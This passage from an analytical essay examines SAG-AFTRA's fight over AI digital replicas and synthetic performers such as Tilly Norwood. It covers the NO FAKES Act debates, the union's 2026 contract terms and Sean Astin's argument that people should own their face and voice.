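To protect people from bad deals, the draft before the senators also allowed them to license their replicas only if they had a lawyer or a union agreement. Senator Thom Tillis said some people saw this as a giveaway to SAG-AFTRA. Crabtree-Ireland replied that it would apply to any union, and that employment law already has protections that workers can waive collectively but not individually. This reasoning fits his view of consent, though the rule would also have benefited the union.

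### Free speech

Crabtree-Ireland argued against broad, automatic free-speech exemptions from the bill. He relied on a 1977 Supreme Court case, *Zacchini*, in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from the performer's claim. Courts have since weighed free speech against the person's claim case by case. Under one test, a use is protected if it turns the person into something new. A comic-book character who is half man and half worm meets that test, but a video game that shows a college football player in his real-life role does not.

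He wanted judges to keep doing this because nobody could predict what the technology would do next. He also argued that free speech includes the right not to have words put in one's mouth, and that a deepfake of him had violated that right. He accepted that the exemptions already in the draft were "not that far off", but did not want Congress to widen them.

Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, objected to judging each case afterwards, because a producer has to know what is legal before spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and may drop the project if the answer is unclear. His example was *Forrest Gump*, in which Tom Hanks's character talks to Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. He said that if the film had needed the consent of the presidents' heirs, the heirs could have censored any portrayal they disliked.

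The singer FKA twigs, who has made an AI version of herself that speaks several languages, gave the best answer to this. She said that viewers know to be a little sceptical when an actor plays a real person, but that a film using the person's exact face and voice looks like an autobiography when it is really the work of "a team of writers in Hollywood". Her point is stronger for a realistic drama about a singer's private life than for *Forrest Gump*, where few viewers would think Kennedy had really met the hero.

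Crabtree-Ireland and Sheffner disagreed most sharply about dead performers. Sheffner argued that the law could protect living performers because replicas threaten their income, a reason that no longer applies after they die. Crabtree-Ireland called this "shocking" and said the right should last forever, so that families could benefit from a lifetime's work. That goes well beyond his argument about consent, because a dead actor can't refuse to say a line, and after a few generations the people deciding for him would never have met him.

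Ramsey thought the draft bill was too broad and vague to be constitutional. She did not object to Congress banning fraudulent replicas, but thought the bill also covered speech that misled nobody. She proposed separate rules for deceptive impersonation, sexual deepfakes and replicas that replace a performance, each with its own exceptions. The first rule would cover the deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland. That deepfake, his strongest example, therefore shows the need for a law against deception, but not necessarily one as broad as he wanted.

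In *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (2024), Ramsey added that the draft held liable anyone who produced an unauthorised replica, even unknowingly. A software company might be sued over what its customers made, or a user might accidentally generate a real person's face because the system had learned from pictures of it. She recommended requiring knowledge for liability, protecting platforms that remove replicas when notified, and letting users challenge a removal.

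The studios soon changed their position. When senators formally introduced the bill on 31 July 2024, the Motion Picture Association (2024) supported it and praised its safeguards for speech. The bill did not include the challenge procedure that Ramsey had asked for until its 2026 version.

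## Owning one's face and voice: Sean Astin's argument

SAG-AFTRA's members elected Sean Astin president on 12 September 2025, on a turnout of about 17%. He beat Chuck Slavin, a background actor, by 79% to 21%, Newsday reported. Astin's mother, the actress Patty Duke, led the Screen Actors Guild from 1985 to 1988. Within three weeks, he was answering questions about a computer-generated actress that the union's consent rules could do little about.

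### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated character who appears in images and video as a young woman with brown hair. Particle6, a London production company, introduced the character in a comedy sketch in July 2025. Hollywood paid little attention until late September, when the company's founder, the Dutch actor and comedian Eline Van der Velden, said at an event in Zurich that talent agencies were interested. She had earlier called Norwood "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", according to Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025).

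The 2023 rules on replicas depend on an identifiable person who can refuse to be copied, such as Johansson, but a studio that wants to use Norwood has nobody to ask. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) quotes the actor Mara Wilson, who raised this problem by asking about the "hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together" to make the character. Even if Wilson was right about how Particle6 made Norwood, none of those women could easily show that the face was hers.

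SAG-AFTRA condemned the AI character Tilly Norwood on 30 September, in a statement printed in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. The union said the software behind Norwood had learned from "the work of countless professional performers" without permission or payment. It added that Norwood had no life experience or emotion to draw on, that audiences weren't interested in such characters, and that Norwood used "stolen performances to put actors out of work". It reminded studios that its contract required them to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer.

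Some of these objections weaken each other. If audiences don't want to watch Norwood, studios have little reason to choose the character over a person, and few actors will lose work. The objection about training holds whatever audiences think. A company could meet it by licensing every performance its software learned from, but that wouldn't help an actor who lost a part to the resulting character.

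Van der Velden had answered her critics two days before the union's statement. She wrote that Norwood was "a creative work", not a replacement for a human being, and that AI was "a new tool, a new paintbrush", according to Fox Business' *SAG-AFTRA condemns AI 'synthetic performers' after artificial actress goes viral*. She compared it to animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery, which she said had taken nothing away from live acting. But puppets need puppeteers, whom SAG-AFTRA represents, and animated films usually hire voice actors. Van der Velden also wanted people to judge AI characters as a separate genre, which is hard to reconcile with looking for an agent and naming Johansson as the competition.

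On its website, *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 now calls Norwood "an awareness project" and asks for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. The same page lists a feature film in development, *Misaligned*, which Stein (2026) covered in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*.

In his first comments on Norwood, Astin said that "nothing will ever replace a human being". The producer Charlie Fink, interviewed for the same story, expected "a ton of synthetic actors", though not in the biggest films.

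### "Anti AI" members

Astin was gloomier by January 2026, when he visited the CES technology show in Las Vegas. He said it was "an absolute certainty" that AI would injure the workforce, and that voice-over work was already "really imperiled", according to TechRadar's *‘This is an unbelievable moment in the course of human history’* (2026). This fits his earlier remark only if he meant that acting would survive, because a voice actor who can't find work has in practice been replaced.

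Astin said that "a healthy chunk of our membership is anti AI". He had used an AI system to plan his visit, and he spent part of it with companies that work on data protection and on tracing where media came from. He had to represent members who opposed the technology while preparing to negotiate terms for its use. He admitted that the union's negotiators had known in 2023 that their language on AI would go out of date.

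### The "Tilly tax"

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland was at CES too, and he proposed making synthetic performers as expensive as real ones. He said that with no money to save, producers would "choose a human every time", The A.V. Club reported. The union's contract with advertisers already worked this way. An advertiser that casts a synthetic performer instead of a person has to pay one and a half times the usual session fee, plus benefit contributions and other costs. A deal with record labels also requires royalties on songs that use a synthetic voice.

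By March the idea was nicknamed the "Tilly tax", according to Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*. The tax avoids the weaknesses of the union's statement about Norwood, because it works no matter whose performances the software learned from or whether audiences like the result. But if a studio were charged only what it would have paid an actor, it would still save some money, because a human actor also needs a costume, a set, a crew and rest. The higher rate in advertising does more to offset those savings than the equal cost Crabtree-Ireland described.

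The studios refused to make the payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap, for *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. But a charge would also have cost them least at that stage, which was a reason to accept it. Talks had opened on 9 February, about four months earlier than usual, and ended in a tentative agreement on 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026).

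### How the 2026 contract restricts synthetic performers

In place of the tax, the studios accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances". They also agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both an actor in person and a digital replica of one. The terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor would have earned.

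Suppose a studio wants a synthetic performer to play a climber who falls from a cliff, because the stunt is too dangerous for a person. It notifies the union and explains what the synthetic performer would add. The union asks why the studio can't use a digital replica of a stunt performer, who would have to agree and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", so the studio would probably struggle to answer.

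The two sides then have about 26 days to bargain, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. If they don't agree and the studio goes ahead anyway, an arbitrator may have to decide whether the synthetic performer added enough value. A producer who has already booked a soundstage might well prefer to hire the stunt performer.

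The studio would have a more interesting case if it argued that the synthetic climber was cheaper and that the savings had paid for a better avalanche scene. TheWrap's sources said the contract has no agreed definition of "significant additional value", so an arbitrator would have to decide whether saving money counts. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this vagueness helps actors because companies don't know how an arbitrator will rule, and he said "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". It may well deter the first studio to consider a synthetic performer, but if an arbitrator ruled in a studio's favour, other studios would learn how to make their case.

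A studio could also avoid the test by hiring an actor to record the climber's lines and generating everything else. The contract defines a synthetic as a character that no natural person voices, so under the summary's wording the climber would not count as one, even though the actor who would have appeared on screen would still have lost the part.

Crabtree-Ireland said the union didn't get a complete ban because it couldn't enforce one against AI companies outside its contracts, and because studios feared losing out to those companies. The first reason is weak, since the union could still enforce a ban against the studios that signed it. The second is better, because a ban might leave unionised studios competing against cheaper films made entirely with synthetic performers, and the studios' human actors could lose work anyway.

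### Better protection for replicas than for training data

The 2026 contract closes several gaps in the 2023 rules on replicas, as the Association of Talent Agents' summary shows.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | A producer could keep using a replica within the consent already given | No use of a replica where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |
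| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Independently created replicas | Fee open to bargaining | At least the daily minimum for a performer, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Storage | No terms | Access only for people with a business need, and reasonable efforts at security |
| Sale of a replica | In the union's reading, the buyer takes on the obligations | The original producer also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the obligations in writing |

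A producer must now have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor. But the producer doesn't automatically have to share that reason, so the actor may have to decide without knowing it.

The contract does much less about training data, although that was one of the union's main complaints about Norwood. A studio must notify the union if it sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available, commercial AI system on its performances. If the union asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including any payment. Actors get no right to refuse and no guaranteed share of the money, and the rule doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system.

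This falls well short of the opt-in licensing that Crabtree-Ireland asked for at the Senate forum in 2023. If someone builds another synthetic performer like Norwood from films that a studio has licensed, the union will find it harder to call the performances stolen, even if the actors never agreed. The union did better with advertisers. SAG-AFTRA told members that its 2025 commercials contract contained "the first restrictions on using performers' work to train A.I. models".

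### "It normalizes the use of AI replicas"

Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026 by 91.42% to 8.58% on a turnout of 19.25%, according to the union's announcement, *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). So about 18% of eligible members voted for it. Astin said the deal reflected members' understanding that protecting the profession "means preparing for change before it arrives".

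Slavin, whom Astin had beaten the previous September, disagreed. "It normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers," he said in the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*. He wanted a firm limit to protect people's jobs. He has a point about replicas, because when a studio has to justify a synthetic performance, the contract lets a replica count as a human one, which gives studios a reason to choose replicas. The person copied gets a say and a payment, but the performers the copy displaces get neither, as with voice replicas in games.

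Other critics in the union thought the "significant additional value" test was too vague to hold, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. They also objected to the contract's length. It runs until 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual, and the union can't strike over AI before then. Astin's account supports the objection to the length, because if the negotiators expected the 2023 language to go out of date within three years, four years is a long time to be bound by its replacement.

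### Astin's testimony to Congress

Since a union contract can't bind outsiders, Astin also campaigned for the NO FAKES Act. By 16 June 2026 the union's open letter supporting the bill had 16,000 signatures, equal to about a tenth of the union's membership. "Unchecked AI can ruin lives," Astin said in a statement quoted by Fuster. On 30 June he made his fullest case for the bill before a House Judiciary subcommittee. His prepared text is *Testimony of Sean Astin*.

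Astin began by saying that for all of human history, people who saw your face knew it was you, and people who heard your voice knew you had spoken. That claim is too sweeping, because con artists used disguises and impressionists copied voices long before computers. But until recently very few people could fake a convincing video of someone talking, so viewers had good reason to trust what they saw.

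He said AI has begun to break that connection. Someone can now make you appear to endorse something you don't believe in or confess to something you know nothing about. This is the best-supported part of his argument, since the deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland fooled even people who knew him.

Astin then argued that a fake can destroy a reputation before the truth comes out. He asked the subcommittee to imagine a performer who wakes up to find a false version of himself on his phone and wonders whether anyone will hire him again. His family can rely on what they know about him, but the public "just keep scrolling". By Crabtree-Ireland's account, Instagram took five days to remove the fake video of him. The lasting damage seems to have been small, since members still approved his contract. But he could correct the record because he led the union whose members were watching, while the humiliated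 teenager Astin also mentioned probably couldn't.

Astin concluded from this that every American "deserves the right to own, as property, their voice and likeness." Many Americans may never own much else, he said, but "the God-given gift of who they are should belong to them". He pointed out that actors are paid for the use of their faces and voices but don't own them "in the wild".

Astin's evidence doesn't fully support his argument that people should own their face and voice. Nearly every harm he described is caused by deception, and a law against deceptive impersonation, like the one Lisa Ramsey proposed to the Senate in 2024, could deal with most of them. Ownership makes more of a difference when nobody is fooled. If a company puts a clearly labelled copy of an actor in a commercial, viewers know it is a copy, but the company has still taken something the actor sells for a living. Astin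 would have had a stronger case for ownership if he had spent more time on examples like this.

### What the software industry objected to

At the same hearing, Christopher Mohr testified for the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents more than 350 companies, including AI developers and publishers. In *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr* (2026), he supported a federal right over digital replicas but objected to how the NO FAKES Act was drafted.

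One of his objections was to the word "property." He argued that a replica that shows a private person in a false light injures her dignity, but the bill would treat it as a violation of intellectual property. Platforms would then lose their usual legal immunity, and Mohr feared they would respond by deleting lawful posts automatically. For the person in the video, though, that potential liability is one of the best practical reasons to call her likeness property, because it gives the platform a reason to take the video down.

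Mohr also thought the bill made it too easy to remove a post and too hard to restore one. The person complaining could sign electronically, while the person who posted the material would need a notary. The procedure for restoring posts did not cover most video-streaming services and app stores. He warned that a developer might be liable for an accidental lookalike because the bill had no general requirement of intent. Senators had, however, added an amendment on purely coincidental resemblance.

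Darrell Issa, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, ended the hearing by promising that "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch", according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES*.

### Selling one's own face

Property can usually be sold, which is awkward for Astin's argument. He told the subcommittee that every human being should "remain the author of their own existence", which sounds like a right nobody should be able to give away. If a young actor owned her face the way people own houses, she could sell it outright to get her first part, and the buyer could use it for the rest of her life.

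The NO FAKES Act prevents this by limiting licences to ten years while the person is alive. The bill creates a more restricted form of property than Astin's words suggest, and a better one for actors. The limits loosen after death. As Mohr noted, the right can last for up to 70 more years and heirs can transfer it, so a company with no connection to the actor could decide what her replica does.

Even a ten-year licence can be a bad deal for someone with little bargaining power. In the podcast interview, Crabtree-Ireland warned performers without a union contract that companies were rushing to secure AI rights through wording that could wipe out the performers' future earnings. According to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026), lawyers at a Chicago conference said many of them were already drafting replica agreements for non-union performers with the NO FAKES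 Act in mind. The law would give those performers something valuable to withhold, but they would have to negotiate without a union.

A YouTube programme that Crabtree-Ireland praised shows how owning a likeness differs from protecting a reputation. Performers who join can have the site search for videos that use their likeness, and can then block those videos, take them down or earn money from them. A singer might be glad to share the income from a fan's harmless tribute, but someone whose replica falsely confesses to a crime would want the video removed rather than a share of its advertising revenue.

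Owning their likenesses would not help actors against Norwood either, because a studio could respect everyone's rights and still cast a face that belongs to no real person.
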